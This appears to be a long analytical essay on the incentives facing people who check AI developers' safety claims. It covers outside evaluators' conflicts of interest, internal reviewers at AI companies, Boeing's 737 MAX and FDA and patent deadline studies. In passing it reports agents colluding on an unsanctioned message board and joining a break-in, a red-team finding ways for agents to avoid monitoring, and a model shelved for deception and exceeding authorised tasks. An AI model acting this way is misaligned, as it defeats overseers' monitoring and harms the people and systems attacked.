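- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings. Companies may redact only to protect a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
- Companies shouldn't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive them.
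- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The first condition would exclude a consulting firm that did a lot of other work for the developer. The second makes it riskier for an evaluator to quietly overlook a problem, because another evaluator on site might report it. It would also help prevent opinion shopping, as long as the developer couldn't choose which reports to publish.

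### Gaps in the standard

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent at all. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), he traced how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is the chief executive of Guidelight, who used to work for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. He asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with oil money stood between them and their inspectors.

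People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and, in December, published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a list of what he considered its loopholes.

His best point is that the checklist's question about jobs covers only evaluators who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in November, it answered no to this question while one of the evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic.

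That answer was correct, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own page of disclosures. The standard's general duty to disclose potential conflicts therefore seems to have brought out the talks when the specific question didn't. Still, disclosing a job offer doesn't make the evaluator want the job any less. Barnes had mentioned the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies as an obstacle to METR's recruitment, so the hope of a job could easily be a larger incentive than any fee METR has refused.

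The independence of former employees is harder to judge. They know where to look for problems, and someone who left in disgust may be too harsh on the company. But they may also have friends or shares there, which could make them too lenient. Asking evaluators about recent employment would at least let readers judge for themselves.

Bak-Coleman also found that the ban on control applies only to "the system provider", the company whose model is being evaluated. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the rival held. His example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire would be under pressure towards false rejection, because a harsh report on OpenAI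 would do Anthropic little harm.

He argues that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's policy, which it designed to be consistent with the standard, suggests he is right. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from people who worked for a developer when they donated. This leaves out an investor in Anthropic who never worked there, and an early employee who had left with a large stake. Such donors may matter more in future. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients.

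It is less clear that a donor's shares in a developer would affect an evaluator's verdict, since they affect her much less directly than a job offer does. The donor is presumably worried about AI, and he would have to care more about the share price than about the work he was funding. The evaluator would also have to know or guess this.

His remaining objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. He is right, but the same is true of almost any standard for evaluators, because the developer decides whether to invite them back. The open letter goes a bit further by asking companies not to retaliate. However, the protections it specifies are against lawsuits and loss of funding, and a company that doesn't renew an agreement can always say it wanted a new evaluator's perspective.

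The general reply to such criticism from AI companies and safety officials is that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging models. Bak-Coleman quotes METR's sensible test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published the full details of the conflict. He thinks the forum's members fail this test as a group. They can reply that an evaluator with no ties to anyone in AI might be unable to tell whether a developer's evidence was any good. Both could be correct, and readers would then have to choose between evaluators they don't quite trust and ones who know too little.

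### The charge of alarmism

Other critics expect METR and similar groups to be too harsh. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported for Axios that critics had singled out some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI catastrophes. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". The critics presumably fear that evaluators who already believe AI is dangerous will conclude that it is, regardless of the evidence.

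Curi's article also reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

An evaluator could have an incentive to refuse claims. If donors give more to organisations that find dangers, she gains a benefit *B* from refusing a claim, and her threshold becomes (*D* + *cA* − *B*)/(*L* + *D*). In the earlier example, the threat to her access added 3 to the top of the fraction. A *B* of 3 would cancel it and return her threshold to 2.4%, while a *B* of 3.5 would make her refuse everything. The two pressures could roughly balance, but nothing ensures that they will.

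Evaluators' beliefs probably shape their safety claims more than donations do. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to apply for a job at METR, so they may work there because of their opinions rather than hold those opinions because of the job. That makes the problem harder to fix, because changing who pays them wouldn't change what they believe.

Both charges can also be true of the same evaluator, who might exaggerate how dangerous AI agents are in general and be too kind about how well Anthropic supervises its own. A developer may not mind a finding that its model is extremely capable. According to Curi, parts of today's evaluation system grew out of efforts to market what new models could do.

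Simply counting critical reports won't settle any of this, because the criticism may be deserved. It would be more useful to compare cases where the two biases predict different things:

| Comparison | If evaluators are lenient to keep their access | If evaluators are disposed to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The same evaluator on companies that do and don't give it access | Kinder to companies that give it access | About equally harsh to both |
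| Evaluators with different beliefs, given the same evidence and equal access | Similar verdicts | Harsher verdicts from those who already feared AI |
| Verdicts checked against later events | Problems appear that the evaluator had played down | Dangers fail to appear when the evaluator said they would |

Each comparison has difficulties. In the first row, evaluators may look lenient because the companies that welcome them really are safer. In the last row, a danger may fail to appear because the company took the warning seriously. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, two honest evaluators can disagree widely, and an outsider will struggle to prove that either is biased.

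### What METR has published

METR's work on OpenAI in 2026 is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which developers capture their outside evaluators. In August, METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, with findings that were plainly bad for OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

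In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported on the system OpenAI used to watch its own agents. Two researchers, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, had tested it for three weeks with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

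OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR less than a month after that report, so METR kept its access despite its criticism. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the break-in and had publicly promised to bring in outside evaluators, so dropping the one that had just criticised it would have looked terrible. A little-known evaluator that reported an awkward finding when the developer was under less scrutiny might lose its access.

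METR has also published results that a committed alarmist would be reluctant to publish. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and agreed with the company's assessment. But Anthropic had assembled the evidence and made the argument, so a critic could equally read METR's agreement as leniency. A randomised trial described in METR's *Why donate?* is harder to read that way. It found that experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which an organisation determined to make AI look powerful would have little reason to advertise. However, a study of programmers' productivity can't show how METR judges catastrophic risks.

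So the published work counts against the crudest version of each charge, but it is much weaker evidence about unpublished reviews. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 private reviews, and ten of them find serious problems. If developers allow everything to appear, the public sees ten critical reports and ten favourable ones. If developers block eight of the critical reports, the public still sees two critical reports alongside the ten favourable ones, and those two may be harsh. They would rule out only the claim that developers block all criticism, which few people had made.

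The critical reports that are published may also be unusual. A developer can more easily approve a report on a problem it has already fixed or that newspapers have already covered. The Hugging Face break-in was public before METR's findings were, and OpenAI could answer the October report by describing its improved monitoring. A report on a problem that nobody else knows about, and that would take a year to fix, is a much better test of an evaluator's freedom to publish. If an evaluator left out such a problem or softened its description in a private draft, critics would see no trace of that decision.

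## Reviewing a claim from inside the company

A developer's own staff often know about a problem before an outside evaluator does. In the weapons example, one tester noticed that rewording a question got a much better answer from the model. A colleague might hear about this over lunch, while an outsider would have to find it herself. Internal reviewers have better information than anyone else who checks the developer's claims, but they also depend on the developer for their whole income.

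### What an internal reviewer can lose

Suppose an internal reviewer would lose 10 units from a false acceptance and 0.5 from a false rejection, and her job is worth 40 to her. If refusing a claim adds a 10% chance that the company will push her out, she loses another 4 units on average by refusing, whether or not she is right. The formula used earlier for an evaluator who fears losing access then gives a threshold of (0.5 + 4)/10.5, or 43%, so she accepts the claim if she thinks the chance that it is false is below 43%. She may also lose a promotion if the manager who wanted the launch writes her performance review.

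Owning shares in the company can make a reviewer either stricter or more lenient. Suppose she owns $2 million of them. Refusing a claim would delay a launch and lower the share price by 1%, costing her $20,000. Accepting a false claim would cost her $1 million if it led to a scandal that halved the price. If every false claim led to such a scandal, then on financial grounds alone she should refuse any claim with more than a 2% chance of being false. If only one false claim in ten caused a scandal before she could sell, that threshold would rise to 20%. Shares therefore encourage much less caution about rare or slow failures than about those that show up quickly.

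She probably also likes her colleagues and believes in the company, which can bias how she reads the evidence without her noticing.

Blame has the opposite effect. If the public would hold her personally responsible for a disaster, her loss from a false acceptance might be 100 instead of 10. With the same threat to her job, her threshold would be 4.5/100.5, or 4.5%, which happens to be close to society's 4.8%. Without that threat, she would be as strict as the overcautious official.

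The reviewer's power also matters. Executives can ignore her if she can only advise them, but if she has a veto, she can stop the release. If she has the right to report past management, she can take her objection to the board of directors without the executives' permission.

An internal reviewer takes the least risk when she only gives advice, because executives who can go ahead anyway have less reason to resent it. She may therefore be franker than a colleague with a veto, though executives are most likely to overrule her on the launches they care about most. A veto has little force if the chief executive can replace whoever holds it. The right to go to the board may help even if nobody uses it, since an executive who expects the directors to hear about an objection needs a decent answer to it.

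### Who decides at three companies

| Company | Who prepares the assessment | Who decides | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts draft a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Must approve in one special case; otherwise hears afterwards |
| OpenAI | Staff report to a Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Chief executive or someone he designates | May reverse the decision |
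| Google DeepMind | Staff prepare a safety case | An internal governance body | Framework gives it no stated role in a particular release |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Other staff criticise the draft, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether it is adequate. Since both must approve the report, the officer seems to have something like a veto, but the chief executive can presumably replace the officer.

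The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, normally receive the report after it has been approved. They must approve it themselves if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies already pose. An extra check makes sense here because a developer can nearly always point to a less careful rival. However, the people who draft the report also influence how much it relies on that argument.

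Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. The public version leaves out important information. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "a very high bar", though the Trust can request an outside review in other cases. Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, a rule its chief executive would fail because he co-founded the company and owns part of it.

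At OpenAI, the chief executive or his delegate appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for renewable one-year terms. The group is only advisory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the same decision process but requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the conditions that might make the justification invalid. This requirement could at least make it harder to forget why the risk was accepted.

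OpenAI's board has stronger formal powers. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a release decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee until 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, now chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, notes that OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general require directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. But directors can act only on the information they receive, and much of it comes from the executives whose decisions they are supposed to check.

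These arrangements can also change at awkward moments. OpenAI's framework said the company expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

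Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework allows a model with certain dangerous capabilities into external use only after the appropriate governance body has judged the safety case adequate. Outsiders can't tell from this who would sign off or how that person could be overruled.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation offers much better evidence about internal review, because two crashes led investigators to examine Boeing's files. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and just over 40 FAA staff oversaw them. Before 2009, the FAA appointed these reviewers individually and dealt with them directly. Under the newer system, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

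In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator session in which MCAS activated wrongly. The Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic, but the committee found no evidence that these employees had told the FAA about the session. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed presenting it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.

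The committee also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to answer. But the second figure is particularly worrying, because a company can't fix the pressure if its staff are afraid to report it.

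Other official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees. Three months later, a committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded that delegation was effective and contributed to safety. In 2021, the department's inspector general found that the FAA hadn't done enough to protect the employees' independence. These findings are partly compatible, since delegation may have worked well on thousands of routine parts and failed on the one that would have been most expensive to reconsider.

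In December 2020, Congress kept the system but reformed it through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually, gave them FAA advisers they could speak to directly, and introduced fines for supervisors who interfered with their work. It also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. These changes made it less risky for the employees to refuse approval, while keeping the people who knew the aircraft best in the role.

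An expert panel created by law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish these employees through their pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first.

An internal reviewer at an AI company is in a weaker position than Boeing's employees were, even before the reform, because those employees acted for a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft. The reviewer at an AI company usually has no equivalent authority to turn to if an executive overrules her.

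### A cancelled launch and a resignation

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

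This shows that internal tests can stop a flagship release at a leading developer, but not who stopped this one. Jain may have persuaded a reluctant chief executive, or everyone may have agreed immediately. The case was also atypical, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to hold the model back even if it didn't care about anyone else. A model that was pleasant to use but helped beginners make weapons would have been a harder test.

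The timing also weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer with strict internal review would refuse 20% of its planned launches, and a lenient one 5%. A refusal would then multiply the odds that the developer is strict by four. But after the Hugging Face break-in, even a lenient developer might have refused 15%, in which case a refusal would multiply the odds by only 1.33.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. That may well be true, but the company had still released two flagship models in under three months, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

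Five days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI. In his three and a half years there, he had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

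In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), Constantin reported that Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson had seen many launches from the inside and gave up a good job to say this. His account is what one would expect if the problem were incentives rather than dishonesty.

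Still, he is one witness, and people who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical of those who stay. His published complaint was mainly about pace and method, so it isn't evidence that any of the 12 reports contained a false claim. Writing a report is also different from deciding on a release, and he may not have seen every discussion between the advisory group and the chief executive.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson could accept that the company was doing all this and still think it was moving too fast. Their main disagreement is over whether OpenAI can safely learn from failures. Releasing a model and fixing what goes wrong gives reviewers quick feedback on their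 mistakes, which is valuable when the mistakes are small but of little use when they lead to a catastrophe the reviewers were supposed to prevent.

OpenAI has moved some way towards his position. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day the cancelled launch became public, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An internal reviewer might find it easier to refuse approval at that stage, before anyone has promised customers a launch date, although the company would still lose money on idle computers.

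### Should the cautious people leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One worry is that the strictest reviewers will be the ones who follow this advice, and the developer will then rely on whoever remains.

Imagine a company with four strict reviewers and four lenient ones. Each strict reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing and objecting to a false claim, each lenient one has a 10% chance, and they judge independently. Together, they will raise at least one objection to 96% of false claims. If two of the strict reviewers leave, this falls to 84%. If all four leave, it falls to 34%. Each strict reviewer could reasonably think her own departure would make little difference, but together their departures would make a large one. The company would hire replacements, but they may not be very cautious if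 they applied after a famous scientist told cautious people to stay away.

However, an objection is useful only if somebody acts on it. The four strict reviewers stop about six extra false claims in every hundred if executives act on one objection in ten, and about 31 if executives act on half. In the first case, the four might do more good at an outside evaluator or a government agency, which struggle to compete with AI companies' salaries. Their presence at the developer could even do harm by making its claims look more trustworthy than they are.

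Reviewers who stay can point to GPT-6.1 Astra as a release that insiders restrained. They can also threaten to leave, which gives executives a reason to listen, but each reviewer can carry out that threat only once. The case for leaving therefore seems strongest for someone whose objections executives have repeatedly ignored, and fairly weak for someone who recently helped stop a launch. Outsiders rarely know which position a reviewer is in. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover companies' internal safety decisions, and an auditor with access to the record of objections could find out how often they changed anything.

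### Making it safer to refuse

Whistleblower protection is meant to reduce what a reviewer loses by objecting. In the example at the start, a 10% chance of losing her job gave the internal reviewer a threshold of 43%. If legal protection halved that chance, her threshold would fall to 24%. If she could also expect compensation for half of what she lost, it would fall to 14%, which is still about three times society's threshold.

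California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on the most serious safety risks and report certain dangers or violations. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Anthropic's policy promises similar protection and requires that at least one board member receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic (2026) has also added a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, which should suit people who aren't sure they have seen one.

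Contracts can undo such protections. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. An employee with $2 million in shares would have had a strong financial reason to stay silent. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Anthropic now promises that no such agreement will stop its staff from raising safety concerns.

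A reviewer's beliefs about the risk matter as much as the law. Bot Mutiny also relayed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company may have had good grounds, and nobody has reported a link to Robinson's resignation. But a colleague who doesn't know the details might become more nervous about passing on a worrying test result.

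Protection can also encourage false rejections. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might file a safety complaint to make the dismissal harder, and a company that fears lawsuits might delay a safe model over a weak objection. A larger limitation is that these laws mostly protect people who report a violation or a serious danger. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is false, because the test groups were small, has neither to report, so her manager can respond to her unwelcome opinion by giving the next review to somebody else.

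## Reviewing against a deadline

Even a reviewer with a secure job may have to give a verdict before she has the evidence. In the weapons example, the head of the test team could have asked for two more weeks to find out why rewording a question got better answers, but she knew her manager wouldn't like it because the company had already picked a launch date.

Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time plus a penalty for whoever misses it. The pressure comes from the penalty, which might be a smaller budget next year or an angry executive.

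A deadline affects reviews differently from a shortage of staff. Without a deadline, an office with too few reviewers builds up a queue, but its reviewers can still take as long as they need over each case. A deadline may make little difference if there are plenty of reviewers, but when there is more work than time, it keeps the queue short by making the reviews less thorough.

### What happens when time runs out

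Suppose the head of testing thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is false, and two more weeks would settle the question. She would lose 10 units from accepting a false claim, so her expected loss from accepting now is 2. Her expected loss from refusing outright is about 4.4, mostly because she might lose her job. If she asks for two weeks, she is certain to lose 3, because everyone will know that she delayed the launch. She accepts the claim because that gives her the smallest expected loss.

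It would be much better for society if the reviewer waited two weeks than if she accepted now. If keeping a safe model off the market for three months does 5 units of harm, a two-week delay does less than 1, while accepting now does 20 on average. But her colleagues will notice a late answer the same day, although they may not discover a bad one for years.

A reviewer might run out of time before reaching a verdict, and then the result depends on the default. American drug law has used two defaults. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the government objected, so an unfinished review let the drug onto the market. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it, so an unfinished review keeps the drug off the market.

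Suppose a reviewer judges perfectly but has time for only 50 of 100 claims. The table shows how the harm from the other 50 depends on the default, using the earlier figures of 100 units for a false acceptance and 5 for a false rejection.

| What happens to unfinished claims | Harm if 20 of the 100 claims are false | Harm if 2 of the 100 claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,000 (10 false acceptances) | 100 (1 false acceptance) |
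| Refused | 200 (40 false rejections) | 245 (49 false rejections) |

When the default answer is "no", time pressure makes reviewers too cautious, which does more harm when false claims are rare. But whatever the legal default is, a reviewer in a hurry may choose the answer that will cause her less trouble. At the FDA, that answer seems to have been approval.

### The clock on drug reviews

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency had to work faster. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the terms. By 1997, the FDA had to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications (those for drugs that promised a significant improvement) within six. The fees would expire every five years, and Congress would not renew them if the agency missed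 its goals. A 1997 law then shortened the standard deadline to ten months.

The goals measured only whether a review was on time. Once a review with a 12-month deadline reached its thirteenth month, finishing it couldn't help the FDA meet its target, so the agency had less reason to hurry it than a review in its eleventh month. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 staff in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005, so the agency wasn't simply short of people.

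In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadline and that these drugs had more safety problems later. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, they studied 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months of the deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest.

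The FDA immediately said that its records of approval times differed from the study's. Three of its analysts, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, challenged the results in the same journal. The original percentages are therefore best treated as a first estimate from disputed data. They also depend on only 21 drugs that manufacturers withdrew or that received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. Fourteen of these were in the group approved near the deadline, so a few wrong dates could have changed the result considerably.

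The FDA also denied that the deadlines affected safety. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, called them "guidelines" and said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready. A spokesman added that managers had permission to miss a deadline if necessary. But managers had received that permission earlier the same year, after the period the study covered.

A fuller study by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 found that before 1992, approvals of standard drugs didn't cluster around the tenth or twelfth month of review. Under the 12-month deadline, approvals surged in the twelfth month, and when Congress moved the deadline to ten months, the surge moved to the tenth. It is hard to explain these changes by anything but the deadline.

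To study safety, they compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, using a sample of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These estimates are very imprecise. Their standard errors imply plausible ranges of about 1.2 to 9 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

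The deadline may not have caused these problems. Reviewers probably approve straightforward drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the deadline, so drugs approved near it could be riskier even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs and adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but they acknowledged they couldn't rule out every other difference. One finding from the 2007 paper helps their case a little. Drugs approved just before the deadline also had a different safety record from those approved after it, even though the most doubtful drugs would be expected to take longest. Perhaps the extra months gave reviewers time to resolve their doubts.

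They also suggested that a hurried reviewer might approve a good drug with a flawed label, for example one that leaves out a dangerous interaction with another medicine. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review and of having too little time to consult outside advisers. Under the deadlines, the FDA did send fewer drugs to its advisory committees before approving them.

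FDA analysts Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged this study too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they said that its data contained clear errors and its analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting both, they found that the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues examined 219 drugs from the FDA's internal database and again found no link between safety problems and when in the review the agency had approved the drugs.

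Both sides deserve some suspicion. The critics worked for the agency whose decisions they were defending, though they also had the best access to its records. Only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, so the critics' study could easily have missed a real effect. The surge of approvals before the deadline is well established, but the harm to patients is only plausible, and the figure of 6.92 is unreliable.

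Neither side studied drugs that the FDA turned down. Carpenter and colleagues left these out partly because the agency didn't consistently publish the data. A rejection also meets the deadline, and it often just sends the work back to the company. If hurried reviewers rejected some good drugs as well as approving some bad ones, these studies would miss the mistaken rejections.

### December approvals and hurried patent examiners

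Reviewers can feel pressure to finish by a certain date even when nobody has set a deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) counted drug approvals by date in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would fall in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% in the other countries. American approvals also increased in the last ten days of each month and in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals increased before Lunar New Year. Approvals did not increase before either holiday in places where people don't celebrate it.

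No agency in the study had an official December target, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break. If they miss that deadline, the only consequence may be a backlog in January.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate is firmer than the American one, which is only weakly significant. Side-effect reports are a poor measure of safety because popular drugs attract more of them, but in the American data the difference remained after the researchers allowed for market size. They also found no sign that December drugs were more novel or that companies timed their applications to be due in December. December drugs did worse in years when officials left more of their approvals until that month.

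These results avoid one weakness of the earlier studies, because how hard a drug is to review has no obvious connection with Thanksgiving. But they don't show that the extra approvals were a mistake. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if regulators are normally too strict, a more lenient review in December might do more good than harm. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but this assumes that the drugs caused the extra deaths in the reports, and it leaves out everyone the drugs helped.

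They also consider why haste would lead officials to approve drugs when the law's default is refusal. Approvals are easy to count, and the FDA mentions them when it asks Congress for money. An official can't easily take credit for a rejection, because nobody sees the harm the drug would have done. Companies and patients also immediately complain about rejections.

Both the law and the examiner's convenience favour approving patents. Examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on an application, according to the law professors Frakes and Wasserman. Wasserman explained in *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman* that the law presumes an application meets the requirements when filed. An examiner who can't find and explain a good reason to reject it in the time allowed is expected to grant the patent.

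When the US Patent and Trademark Office promotes examiners, it gives them less time for each application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed the same examiners through promotions and found that they then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Giving every examiner as much time as a beginner gets would mean about 20% fewer patents a year, according to Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014).

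Comparing each examiner with her earlier self rules out the possibility that the office promotes lenient people. If experience had made her better at recognising good applications, the extra patents should have been good ones, but Frakes and Wasserman found that they were of below-average quality. This is probably the clearest evidence that reviewers with less time give the default answer more often. It concerns hours per case rather than a single deadline, but examiners also have quotas to meet every two weeks, so they can't make up the time by finishing late.

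Removing the deadline could have drawbacks. In 2011, the patent office changed its quota system to stop examiners from finishing so much of their work at the end of each period. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, point out that a quota with a deadline gives people some flexibility. An examiner can spend longer on a hard application this week and make up for it with easy ones the next, which she couldn't do if the office measured her speed on every application.

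### Testing time at AI companies

A model's launch date is a deadline for everyone who reviews it, and the developer chooses both the date and the consequence of missing it. Safety frameworks generally require the developer to finish its own assessment before release, so the launch is supposed to wait if internal reviewers run late. Outside evaluators usually can't delay a launch, so the model is released by default even if they haven't finished.

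One of the best-known accounts of rushed testing dates from July 2024, when The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

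In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas testers had had six months with GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model that month, said it had tested the model in a relatively short time and only with simple tools around it.

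Both newspapers relied heavily on anonymous sources, who may have been the unhappiest people on the project. A week of testing may also be enough for a model that differs little from the last one. But the comment about GPT-4 is worrying, because a team with a week to test that model would presumably have found nothing and honestly reported so.

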